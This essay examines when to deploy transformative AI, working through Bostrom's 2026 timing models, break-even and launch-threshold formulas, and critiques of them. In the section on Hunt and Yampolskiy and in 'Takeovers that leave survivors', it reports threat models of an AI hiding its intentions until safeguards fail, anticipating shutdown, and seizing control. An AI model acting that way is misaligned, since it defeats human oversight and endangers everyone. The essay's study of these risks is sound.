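# Criteria for deciding when to deploy transformative AI under mortality and catastrophe risk

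## What is being decided, and what could a deployment criterion measure?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the human condition at least as much as the industrial revolution did. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats it as closely related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence, which far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Whoever controls such a system can deploy it now, deploy it later, or never deploy it. Deployment, or launch, means putting the system into full use.

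The decision is whether to launch a transformative AI system now, wait, or never launch it. A system launched before anyone knows how to make it safe might kill everyone. Waiting gives researchers time to lower that risk, but people whom the system could have saved from disease and old age die in the meantime. Never launching it removes this particular danger but also gives up the cures. A deployment criterion is a rule for choosing among these options. It specifies which outcomes to count and how much risk is worth taking for them.

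The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, but he cites no source. That is about 62 million people a year, or a little under 0.8% of a world population of some eight billion. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence would lower everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Some 16,000 people a day would still die at that rate, so not all of the current deaths can be attributed to waiting.

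Waiting also exposes humanity as a whole to other dangers. McAleese distinguishes state risks from step risks. State risks, such as asteroid strikes or nuclear war, accumulate for as long as the world stays vulnerable, while step risks come all at once with a single event, such as the creation of a superintelligence. A safe superintelligence might end many of the state risks, so delay lowers the step risk but lets state risks accumulate. Bostrom describes the choice as one between "different risky trajectories", with no safe option as the baseline.

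### The basic terms

A mortality hazard is the yearly rate at which living people die. If it stays constant, remaining life expectancy is one divided by the hazard. Bostrom uses a hazard of 2.5% a year before launch (m0), which gives 40 years, and 1/1,400 a year (about 0.07%) after a successful launch (m1), which gives 1,400 years.

The constant annual hazard of 2.5% is a simplification. Among eight billion people, it would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's daily count. A constant hazard gives everyone the same risk of death, but real deaths cluster in old age. A delay of a year or two therefore leads to fewer deaths than the constant hazard implies.

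The catastrophe probability (p) is the chance that deployment kills everyone. Bostrom also allows a wider reading, in which p is the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of one person in ten both give p = 10%, although only the first risks human extinction.

An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone means 800 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in 13 years.

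Counting years of life instead of deaths changes the comparison. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life multiplied by a weight for how good it is, so ten years in poor health at a weight of 0.5 count as five QALYs. Someone who dies at 85, a year before a successful launch, has lost a few years by ordinary reckoning, but more than a thousand if the launch would have restored them to youth. In some calculations very high risks come out as acceptable, and that result depends heavily on counting the larger loss.

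We must also decide whose lives to include in the sum. On the person-affecting view, we count only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, we also count the lives of people whose existence depends on our choice. Suppose that a delay of 150 years would make a catastrophe far less likely. Everyone alive today would be dead by the end of it, so the delay is almost entirely a loss on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, it could do far more good than harm, because all later generations would have a better chance of living.

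The two views also assign very different losses to a one-year delay. Nearly 0.8% of living people die in a year. McAleese cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending humanity, which is about one in a million per year if spread evenly. Human-made dangers, such as engineered pathogens, add to that risk, but by a much less certain amount.

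### Developing a system and deploying it

Arguments about "a pause" often don't distinguish between pausing before AGI is technically ready to deploy and pausing afterward. Bostrom divides the time before launch into the period until AGI is ready and any deliberate pause after that. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it directly and use its abilities in their own work. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing quickly, then waiting briefly before full deployment.

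The lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy want the pause to start now, during development. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), they argue that nobody can control an AI capable of improving itself. They expect that such a system might hide its intentions until safeguards no longer held it, and that it would foresee any attempt to switch it off. If they are right, a finished system is dangerous even before it leaves the laboratory, and a pause between development and deployment protects much less than Bostrom supposes. His timing models place all the AI catastrophe risk at launch. He concedes that a real launch may be gradual, with no single date, but expects the main considerations to carry over.

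A second confusion is between two meanings of "acceptable risk". The break-even risk is the highest catastrophe probability at which launching now is better than never launching. The launch threshold is the probability below which launching now is better than waiting for more safety work. Suppose a patient will die within the year without an operation, and the operation kills three patients in ten. Operating now is better than never operating, but if a surgeon who loses only one patient in ten arrives next month, the patient should wait for her. The 30% risk is then below the break-even risk but above the launch threshold.

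In Bostrom's figures, the break-even risk is about 97% with 40 years of remaining life before launch and 1,400 after it. But if safety work cuts the catastrophe probability by 10% a year, the launch threshold is only about 19%. With a starting risk of 50%, it is then best to wait more than nine years.

The two figures coincide only when safety work achieves nothing, since waiting then does not reduce the risk. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that some of Bostrom's cases call for immediate launch at a catastrophe probability of 95%. They do, but in the basic timing model this happens only when safety progress is zero. If the risk falls by even 0.1% a year, the best launch date at 95% is almost 17 years away.

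### Russian roulette or surgery

One of the two analogies that dominate the public argument is Russian roulette. Hunt and Yampolskiy compare building superintelligence to playing it "with a live round in almost every chamber". The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the same image at a media roundtable in 2024, calling it unacceptable that private entities play "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain", according to the International Telecommunication Union's *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*. He used it again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The European Conservative's *Top Scientist* (2026).

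The analogy assumes that declining to play is safe. A player who puts the revolver down goes home unharmed, so almost no prize could justify pulling the trigger. Hunt and Yampolskiy make this assumption explicit when they write that there is "no hurry to develop superintelligence".

Bostrom rejects the comparison on this point. He instead compares the decision to one facing a patient with advanced heart disease, who can expect to live several more months and whose daily risk of a fatal heart attack is slowly rising. Bypass surgery might kill the patient during the operation, but if it succeeds, it gives many more years in better health. The patient will die without surgery, so the sensible questions are how risky the operation is and whether a better surgeon is on the way.

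The two sides disagree about what happens to those who decline, which depends on who the patient is. The number of bullets does not settle this disagreement, since even a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded has an 83% chance of killing, below Bostrom's break-even figure of 97%.

The surgery analogy suits the person-affecting view fairly well and the impersonal view badly. An individual will die without treatment, although the average person has decades left and so has much more to lose than a patient with months. New people are born as others die, however, and the species has no known terminal illness. Bostrom answers the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by observing that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. That is true of each individual but need not be true of the species.

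In Russell's version, the people who pull the trigger stand to profit, and they point the gun at everyone else as well as themselves. The heart patient analogy does not address this. In a comment on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit made the related objection that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and hands the decision about surgery to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably decides, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can still inform the decision. That reply works for one patient, but deployment would be a single operation on eight billion people, who differ in age and health and may not agree about it.

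### The question since 2003

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom examined the opportunity cost of delayed technological development and found that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be worth accepting if they lower existential risk. He also discussed the case for speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, the person-affecting perspective favours speed because people now alive may die within the century and advanced technology might save them.

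According to the summary, however, someone who holds the person-affecting view should fear catastrophe more once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life through specific technologies, because living people then have more to lose. Bostrom (2026) similarly finds that effective anti-ageing treatments that did not require full AGI deployment could push the best launch date well into the future.

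Formal models came later. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching against the background risk of extinction and derived the greatest launch risk worth taking. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the tolerable risk in Jones's model rises greatly once AI can also reduce mortality. Bostrom (2026) analyzed when deployment would be best for people alive today, taking into account safety progress, discounting, quality of life, risk aversion and safety tests.

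Bostrom acknowledges that the paper leaves a great deal out. It does not analyze the question from the impersonal view; according to a note at the head of the forum version, he set this aside for future work "which might never get done". He also excludes what he calls arcane considerations, including simulation theory, digital minds with moral status and infinite ethics. He considers how different launch dates suit the old and the young or the rich and the poor, but not which countries or developers would gain most from a successful launch. He assumes that someone could choose the launch date, while admitting that nobody has such control, so the results do not by themselves support any particular policy. In the forum discussion, he said that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and that he regards it as a possible component of a more plausible, more complex view.

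Häggström thinks these disclaimers allow Bostrom to advance a reckless conclusion and then disown it. He also objects that the paper omits consent and most of what people want, including their wishes for future generations. The paper's wording gives him some support. In the conclusions, Bostrom presents the surgery comparison as the appropriate one without repeating in that sentence that it rests on a person-affecting count. The paper's two versions also differ on the central claim that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, which is "clear" in one version and only "plausible" in the other. The calculations are best read as conditional on the goal of maximising existing people's life-years.

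A deployment criterion could maximise something else. Some proposed criteria either forbid certain risks or require someone's agreement before deployment, rather than maximising anything.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Expected life-years and QALYs | How much life, weighted by its quality, people alive today can expect under each launch date |
| Growth-model welfare | The value of higher consumption and longer lives, set against the risk of extinction |
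| A rule that responds to safety evidence | Whether the latest tests and research put the catastrophe probability low enough to launch |
| Interests of future people | The chance that humanity survives, and the value of the lives that would follow |
| Fairness among the living | How the gains and risks fall on old and young, sick and healthy, poor and rich |
| Consent and rights | Whether the people exposed to the risk have agreed to it, and whether anyone may impose it if they have not |
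| A fixed risk limit | Whether the catastrophe probability lies below a set ceiling, however large the benefits |

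## When does early deployment raise the life expectancy of people alive today?

The simplest criterion is the number of years that people now alive can expect to live. It weights all years equally, regardless of when they come or how good they are. Bostrom starts with this criterion, though his first model can also weight years by quality. His later models add discounting and risk aversion.

### Launching now or never

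Suppose first that the only choice is between launching today and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average living person has 40 years left. A successful launch raises that to 1,400 years, and a catastrophe reduces it to zero. If the catastrophe probability is p, launching gives an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years. This exceeds 40 when

p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

At a 97% risk of catastrophe, launching transformative AI still gives people alive today an average of 42 more years of life. At 98%, the average falls to 28 years, which is less than they could expect without it.

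Bostrom derives the figure of 1,400 years from death rates among the young. In developed countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from external causes. Someone who never aged and faced a 0.07% risk of death every year would live 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Bostrom thinks this estimate is conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. When a commenter on the forum version called the number arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the AI risk is high. The exact figure makes little difference to the break-even risk, which is 96.8% for 1,250 years and 98% for 2,000 years, the life expectancies at the two ends of the range of death rates.

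The figure of 40 years is also rough, and probably somewhat low. Bostrom subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. That average includes people who die in childhood, so people who have already reached 30 can expect to live past 73. Even 45 years would lower the break-even risk only to 96.8%.

Whether the new medicine can reverse ageing matters far more. Bostrom also considers a launch that adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 years left instead of 40. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. A launch with a 50% risk would leave people with 30 expected years, ten fewer than without a launch. The 97% figure depends on the assumption that aligned superintelligence could quickly deliver biological immortality, which *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a forum post introducing the paper, lists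 among its assumptions and accepts as true.

The break-even risk can be high even if very long lives are unlikely. Suppose a successful launch has a one-in-ten chance of leading to 1,400-year lives and otherwise adds 20 years. Life expectancy after success is then 194 years, and the break-even risk is 79%. Expected life-years give great weight to a small chance of a very long life, so anyone who doubts that such a chance should dominate the decision disagrees with the criterion itself.

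In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. He concluded that spreading AI safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, presumably because making a system somewhat safer could lead such actors to launch it.

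### Choosing a launch date

In practice, people can also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom's basic timing model assumes that the catastrophe probability falls by the same proportion each year:

p(t) = p0·exp(−rt)

Here p0 is the risk if launched today, t is the delay in years and r is the rate of safety progress. With mortality hazards of m0 before launch and m1 after a successful one, the expected number of remaining years for someone alive today is then

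E(t) = [1 − exp(−m0·t)]/m0 + exp(−m0·t) × [1 − p(t)]/m1

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1/m1 years that follow success.

To find the best date, compare what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer. They lose the post-launch lives of those who die in the meantime and would have survived the launch, at a rate of m0(1 − p)/m1. They gain a safer launch, worth rp/m1, and also live through the extra time itself, which is worth 1. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains no longer exceed the loss:

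r·p + m1 = m0(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the launch threshold:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

If today's risk is already below p*, launching at once is best. Otherwise the best delay is the time that the risk takes to fall to p*:

t* = (1/r)·ln(p0/p*)

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and a 10% yearly cut in risk (r = 0.105), the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. A starting risk of 20% is only just above it, so the best delay is about eight months. From 50%, the risk takes about 9.4 years to fall to the threshold. The formulas give these results for other rates of safety progress:

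| Yearly cut in risk | Launch threshold | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 31.8% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, a year of waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime, so launching is better than waiting even at a high level of risk. Very fast progress makes it worth waiting until the risk is low, but the risk soon falls that far. The best delay is longest at intermediate rates of progress. From a starting risk of 50%, it peaks at about 9.6 years, when safety work cuts the risk by 7% or 8% a year.

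A commenter who recoded the model found a misprint in Bostrom's table of delays. For a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the table lists a delay of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

The gain from choosing the best launch date depends heavily on the starting risk. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. If it starts at 20%, waiting the recommended eight months adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120. The same commenter calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy could wait 11 years, when the risk would be about 6%, a third of its level at eight months. Someone with even a modest reason beyond their own life-years to care about survival could therefore choose a much later launch.

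The commenter who questioned the 1,400-year figure also thought that a million or a billion years would make immediate launch best for all but extreme settings. Bostrom replied that this does not happen in his later models, which include discounting and diminishing returns to extra life. It does not happen in the basic model either. If the risk falls by 10% a year, even an endless life after launch raises the risk threshold for immediate launch only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because a longer life after launch increases the loss from dying while waiting and the loss from a failed launch in the same proportion.

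A small gain in longevity changes the timing. If success adds only 20 years of life, the threshold falls to 6.4%, and the best delay from a 20% starting risk is nearly 11 years.

### How fast people actually die

The weakest input is the constant 2.5% annual risk of death, which is more than three times the actual rate. Bostrom's daily count of deaths, in a population of 8.2 billion, comes to about 0.76% a year.

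The break-even risk of 97% survives this correction, since it depends only on how many years people have left on average. The launch threshold does not. Whether to wait a little longer depends on how many people die during that wait, so the rate that belongs in the threshold formula is the current one. With 0.76% in place of 2.5% and a 10% yearly cut in risk, today's threshold is

(0.0076 − 0.0007)/(0.0076 + 0.1054) ≈ 6.1%

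This calculation, which Bostrom does not make, implies that launching with a 10% probability of catastrophe is too early even for people who care only about their own life expectancy. Under his basic model, that launch would be justified immediately.

The death rate among people now alive will rise from 0.76% as they grow older, however. One simple way to allow for this is to start the hazard at 0.76% and increase it by a fixed proportion each year, chosen so that average remaining life is still 40 years. This requires growth of about 3.7% a year, which doubles the hazard roughly every 19 years. About 9% of people now alive would then die within ten years, compared with 22% under a constant hazard with the same average remaining life.

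The launch threshold now rises over time while the catastrophe probability falls, and the best date is when the two meet. With a 10% yearly cut in risk, the results are:

| Risk if launched today | Best delay, constant 2.5% hazard | Best delay, hazard rising from 0.76% | Risk at launch, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 5.0% |
| 10% | None | 3.5 years | 6.9% |
| 20% | 8 months | 8.3 years | 8.3% |
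| 50% | 9.4 years | 14.8 years | 10.5% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 18.2 years | 11.7% |

If the starting risk is 20%, waiting eight years gives a life expectancy of about 1,200 years, compared with 1,120 for an immediate launch. The pattern is similar at other rates of safety progress. If safety work cuts a 50% risk by 5% a year, the best delay rises from 8.8 years to about 17. If it halves the risk each year, the best delay rises from 3.9 years to 5.4.

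A smooth curve cannot reproduce the world's actual mix of ages. A full calculation would apply the death rates in a United Nations life table to each age group, but it could lengthen the best delay only to a limited extent. If the death rate among people now alive stayed at 0.76% indefinitely, the best delay would be 11.3 years for a starting risk of 20% and 20 years for a starting risk of 50%. It could be longer only if that death rate fell.

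The commenter who recoded the model also asked whether a planner who reran it every year would ever launch, since the average person would always have about 40 years left. In Bostrom's basic model, the planner would launch, because the threshold for launching stays the same while the risk keeps falling. After one year, a nine-year wait becomes an eight-year wait.

The problem is smaller with realistic death rates. People alive today will become less willing to wait as they age, but new births keep the population younger. A planner who counts whoever is alive at the time would therefore keep using a threshold of around 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, that planner would launch after about 11 years, three years later than is best for the people alive at the start. Bostrom mentions a more extreme case in a footnote, in which the people who influence the date are always neither very old nor very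 sick, and each new group may have its own reasons for delay.

### The price of a year's delay

The same reasoning applies to a one-year delay. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone. If we wait a year, about 62 million people die, of whom 80%, or 50 million, would have survived the launch. But everyone who lives through the year gains a year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1,400 of a post-launch life per person, or about six million such lives in total. The net loss is about 44 million lives. Each percentage point of catastrophe risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by a little over half a percentage point.

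| Risk if launched today | Cut needed with a 2.5% hazard | Cut needed with a 0.76% hazard | Second cut as a share of today's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 points | 0.65 points | 13% |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 0.54 points | 2.7% |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 0.31 points | 0.6% |

The cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay is smaller when the launch is more dangerous, because fewer of the people who die during that year would have survived the launch. The required cut is also much easier to argue about than a launch date. At a 20% risk, anyone who wants to launch immediately for the sake of people now alive has to believe that another year of safety work would leave the risk at about 19.5% or higher.

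That result assumes that the year of waiting is no more dangerous than an ordinary year. Bostrom fears it could be, because AI systems just short of AGI might help people make new biological weapons, fill the skies with autonomous drones, destabilise politics or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to cause a major war. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, and he tests doubling his 2.5% hazard to 5%. In the basic model with a 10% yearly safety gain, this would raise the launch threshold from 18.6% to 31.7%. Doubling the actual death rate instead would raise the threshold from about 6% to 12%, still below the 18.6% that Bostrom's formula gives with no added danger.

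### Longer lives without superintelligence

The go/no-go model compares superintelligence with a world in which medicine never improves much. One critic in the forum discussion called this a glaring omission, complaining that Bostrom varies the rate of safety progress, the discount rate and the degree of risk aversion, but includes other routes to long life only as a sensitivity check and never estimates their probability.

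A defender replied that Bostrom addresses this in a section on shifting mortality rates. Bostrom writes there that anti-ageing treatments could justify a much later launch before they exist, because people who foresaw them would already expect to survive a longer wait. In his example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for AGI would then carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years now, because the wait would consist of five years at the present rate and 45 years at a tenth of it.

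This example works even with Bostrom's high death rate, if we apply the 90% fall to all deaths. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, launching after 50 years gives people about 1,145 expected years of life, compared with 1,121 if we launch after eight months.

The critic acknowledged the section but replied that it answers a different question, because Bostrom shows what would happen if mortality fell without asking how likely a fall is in the next 20 to 40 years. The critic is right, and the missing probability matters a good deal. Let b be the average living person's chance of reaching a 1,400-year life expectancy without superintelligence. Never launching then gives 40 + 1,360b expected years, and the break-even risk becomes 97.1% × (1 − b), which is 87% if b is 10% and 49% if b is 50%. Because some people alive today will die before the treatment arrives,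 b is smaller than the probability that somebody eventually invents it.

Bostrom gives reasons to think the chance is low in the near term. New medicines must go through long clinical trials, then take more time to reach enough people to affect global death rates. He also told a commenter that technical progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this possible speedup as another reason to put any pause as late as possible, when the available AI is most useful to medical researchers. These reasons for a small b are plausible, but he does not estimate it, and his main tables in effect set it to zero.

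Commenters also raised cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, some deaths during a delay would not be permanent. Bostrom thinks there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that current methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up, and he considers the social obstacles formidable. Halving the number of permanent deaths, through cryonics or better medicine, would lower today's launch threshold from about 6% to about 3%.

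In the extreme case, ordinary medicine lowers mortality to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence. The threshold formula then gives a maximum acceptable risk of zero, because launching can no longer save any life-years. Bostrom still finds finite delays in this case because he also counts a better quality of life after launch and discounts the future. The delays become longer with his medium discount rate, though not dramatically, and some become very long with a lower rate.

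### The wait for treatment

Bostrom doubts that near-AGI medicine would reduce death rates quickly, because clinical trials and distribution are slow, but in his models mortality falls at the moment of a successful launch. Superintelligence might discover treatments much faster than human researchers, but someone would still have to test them, manufacture them and deliver them to eight billion people.

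A lag between launch and treatment makes little difference if the hazard is constant. If treatment arrives ten years after launch, a successful launch is worth about 1,100 expected years of life instead of 1,400, and the break-even risk falls from 97.1% to 96.4%. The launch threshold falls only from 18.6% to 18.5%, because most people who die during those ten years would have died whether the launch came this year or next.

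When the death rate rises with age, a lag between launch and treatment favours launching earlier. If treatment again takes ten years to arrive, postponing the launch by a year means failing to save the people who would die about ten years from now, when today's population will be older and more of them will die each year. Under the rising hazard used above, the lag raises today's threshold from about 6% to about 9% and shortens the best delay for a risk that starts at 20% from 8.3 years to 5.9. The lag therefore offsets part of the correction for realistic death rates, but the best delay is still several years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model.

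### Takeovers that leave survivors

Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. It might take control and leave many people alive, so the probability of catastrophe can be lower than the probability of a takeover. He therefore suggests that the highest tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could be above 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%.

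If a takeover kills half of humanity on average, each person's chance of death is only 50% even when a takeover is certain, well below the break-even risk. A 20% chance of such a takeover counts as p = 10% in the timing model. At that risk, launching immediately is optimal in Bostrom's basic model, while waiting three and a half years is optimal in the version with realistic death rates.

But this assumes that survivors of a takeover would get the same 1,400 years of healthy life as under an aligned system, and there is no obvious reason why an AI that had seized power against human wishes would provide that. If the surviving half could expect only their ordinary 40 years, the tolerable probability of takeover would be 98.6%, only slightly above the original figure. If survivors lived worse or shorter lives than people do now, the tolerable probability would be lower.

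Survival could also be worse than death. One commenter on Bostrom's forum post objected that he leaves out futures in which many people end up in inescapable servitude, perhaps because a few powerful people have aligned the AI to themselves. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also counts neglect of outcomes worse than extinction among the biggest weaknesses of Bostrom's paper. It suggests that Bostrom may have set these outcomes aside as "arcane", but notes that ordinary people can easily imagine their political enemies winning permanently.

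The go/no-go model gives only positive weights to life after launch, so it cannot represent a future worse than death. Allowing negative weights changes the result considerably. Suppose a takeover kills nobody but leaves everyone with 1,400 years of life, each as bad as an ordinary year is good. The highest tolerable probability of takeover is then about 49%. By Bostrom's measure, the probability of catastrophe would be zero in this case, because everyone survives the takeover.

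## How do discounting, quality of life and risk aversion change the answer?

If we judge a launch only by life expectancy, we count every year equally, no matter when it comes or how good it is. We also assume that people would stake their remaining years on any gamble that raises their life expectancy. We can drop these assumptions one at a time, starting from the case in which safety work cuts the catastrophe probability by 10% a year and the launch threshold is 18.6%.

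### Discounting later years

Pure time preference (ρ) is the yearly rate at which a benefit loses weight only because it comes later. At 3%, a year of life loses half its weight if it is 23 years away and 95% if it is a century away. Bostrom warns against using ρ to account for the chance of dying before the benefit arrives, because the mortality hazards already include it.

Discounting adds ρ to each hazard, so the value of a remaining life is one divided by the sum of the two. At 3%, the 1,400 years after a successful launch shrink to 32.6 discounted years, and the 40 years without one shrink to 18.2. The launch threshold becomes

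p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r)

which is 0.0243/0.1604, or 15.1%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. From 50%, it rises from 9.4 years to 11.3.

Discounting has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. Even 44% is probably too high, because a constant hazard implies that many people will die soon. If everyone instead lived exactly 40 more years, those years would be worth 23.3 discounted years, and the break-even risk would be about 28%.

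The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a prudent person cares equally about all parts of their life, except where some are less certain than others. A year of good health in 2150 will feel no less good to the person living it than a year now. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,300 expected years that follow the first century after launch are worth only a year and a half now, which is hard to defend as a view about what is good for someone.

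Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for discounting our own future in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He suggested that we may rationally care less about our later selves if they will share fewer of our memories, aims and traits. An 800-year-old may have little in common with the 30-year-old she once was. But this is a reason to discount later life for psychological change, which need not happen at 3% a year, and it gives little reason to discount the next decade. A simpler argument for discounting is that many people prefer earlier benefits, and a criterion meant to serve existing people should respect their preferences.

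People may not discount the future at a constant rate. Bostrom describes a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water and then hesitates. A constant rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain this. People with such preferences might agree on a launch date, then postpone it every time it arrived.

Health agencies routinely discount QALYs. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) set a standard rate of 3.5% in its 2022 manual, and an American expert panel on cost-effectiveness recommended 3% in 2016. NICE allows 1.5% when patients would otherwise die or live in very poor health and the treatment restores them to nearly full health for a very long time. A successful launch would fit that description well.

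These rates include more than pure time preference, though. The British Treasury's standard 3.5% consists of two percentage points for expected income growth, one for the risk of catastrophe and half a point for pure impatience. Income growth makes later money less valuable, but not later years of life, and the timing model already includes the risk of catastrophe. At the remaining 0.5%, the launch threshold is 17.9% and the break-even risk is 81%.

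### Better years after launch

Write q0 for the quality weight of a year of life before launch and q1 for the weight after it. The launch threshold is then

p* = [(m0 + ρ) − (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ)]/(m0 + ρ + r)

If life after launch is twice as good and ρ is 3%, the risk threshold for immediate launch rises from 15.1% to 24.7%. The best time to launch a system with a 20% risk is then immediately, rather than after 2.6 years. For a starting risk of 50%, the best delay falls from 11.3 years to 6.7.

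| Discount rate | Same quality | Twice as good | Ten times as good | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 19.1% | 19.2% |
| 1.5% | 16.7% | 22.1% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| 3% | 15.1% | 24.7% | 32.4% | 34.3% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 38.8% | 41.6% |

Without discounting, quality of life hardly affects the launch threshold, because the 1,400 years of life after launch already outweigh the years before it. Discounting gives those later years less weight, so quality of life matters more.

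The ceiling in the last column is (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r). It assumes that life after launch would be so good that the years before it count for nothing by comparison, so people care only about their chance of reaching it and how soon they get there. At ρ = 3%, waiting a year reduces the value of a successful launch by 5.5%, 2.5% through deaths and 3% through impatience. Waiting also makes success more likely. At a risk of 34.3%, the loss and the gain are equal, at about 3.6 percentage points a year. Above that risk, the gain is larger, however good life after launch would be. Like a longer life after launch, a better one cannot by itself justify launching at a 50% risk that is falling by a tenth each year.

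The choice between launching now and never launching has no such ceiling. With 3% discounting, the break-even risk for that choice rises from 44% to 72% if life becomes twice as good, and to 94% if it becomes ten times as good.

The table also shows that a higher discount rate lowers the threshold when quality stays the same but raises it when life improves. A catastrophe soon after launch takes away the near years, which discounting leaves almost intact, while most of the years gained are far off. That favours delay. But an impatient person also dislikes waiting for a better life to begin, which favours haste. Bostrom notes that the second effect wins if the improvement is large enough. Setting the two effects equal gives the turning point:

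q1/q0 = 1 + (m0 − m1)/r

In the example this is 1.23, whatever the discount rate. If life after launch is more than 23% better, impatience favours an earlier launch.

Whether quality would improve by that much depends on what the weights measure. Health economists often obtain them with time trade-off questions, asking people how many healthy years would be as good as, say, ten years with a given illness. An answer of six gives the illness a weight of 0.6. Full health has a weight of one, so if the average person is now at 0.85, perfect health for everyone would raise average quality by about 18%. Bostrom's doubling therefore has to include gains beyond health, such as wealth, freedom and new abilities, and his tenfold case depends on them almost entirely. Nobody has measured how people would trade life-years for such gains, and some people may expect losses. In the forum discussion, Bostrom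 agreed that a QALY calculation misses some of people's preferences, including a wish to live in a world they understand.

These assumptions matter even more if we replace the 2.5% hazard with the actual death rate of about 0.76%. The threshold is then 6.1% without discounting and 4.8% with a 3% discount rate, but it rises to 15.6% if we keep the 3% rate and assume life after launch is twice as good. At that rate, only about a fifth of the loss from waiting comes from deaths, and the rest comes from discounting. A planner who launches at a 15% risk is therefore mostly hurrying to improve people's lives, which is a weaker justification for risking everyone's death than saving those who would otherwise die.

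### When extra years are worth less

People who simply add up QALYs should accept a coin flip between dying at once and living twice their remaining years plus one day. *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality* (Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson, 1997) showed that the QALY measure follows from risk neutrality towards gambles over length of life in every state of health. Most people would refuse the flip. One explanation is that extra years add less value as a life gets longer, so the second 40 years add less than the first.

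Bostrom models this with the function

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where x is the amount of life and γ is relative risk aversion. If γ is zero, every year counts equally. At higher values, the function flattens as x grows. Comparing 40 certain years with a gamble on 1,400, and leaving out discounting and quality, we get a break-even risk of 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ).

| γ | Value of 1,400 years relative to 40 | Break-even risk |
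|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 times | 97% |
| 0.26 | 13.9 times | 93% |
| 0.5 | 5.9 times | 83% |
| 0.9 | 1.4 times | 30% |

When γ is 1 or more, this function makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no risk of it is acceptable. Jones can set γ to 2 or more because his function applies to consumption instead of lifespan.

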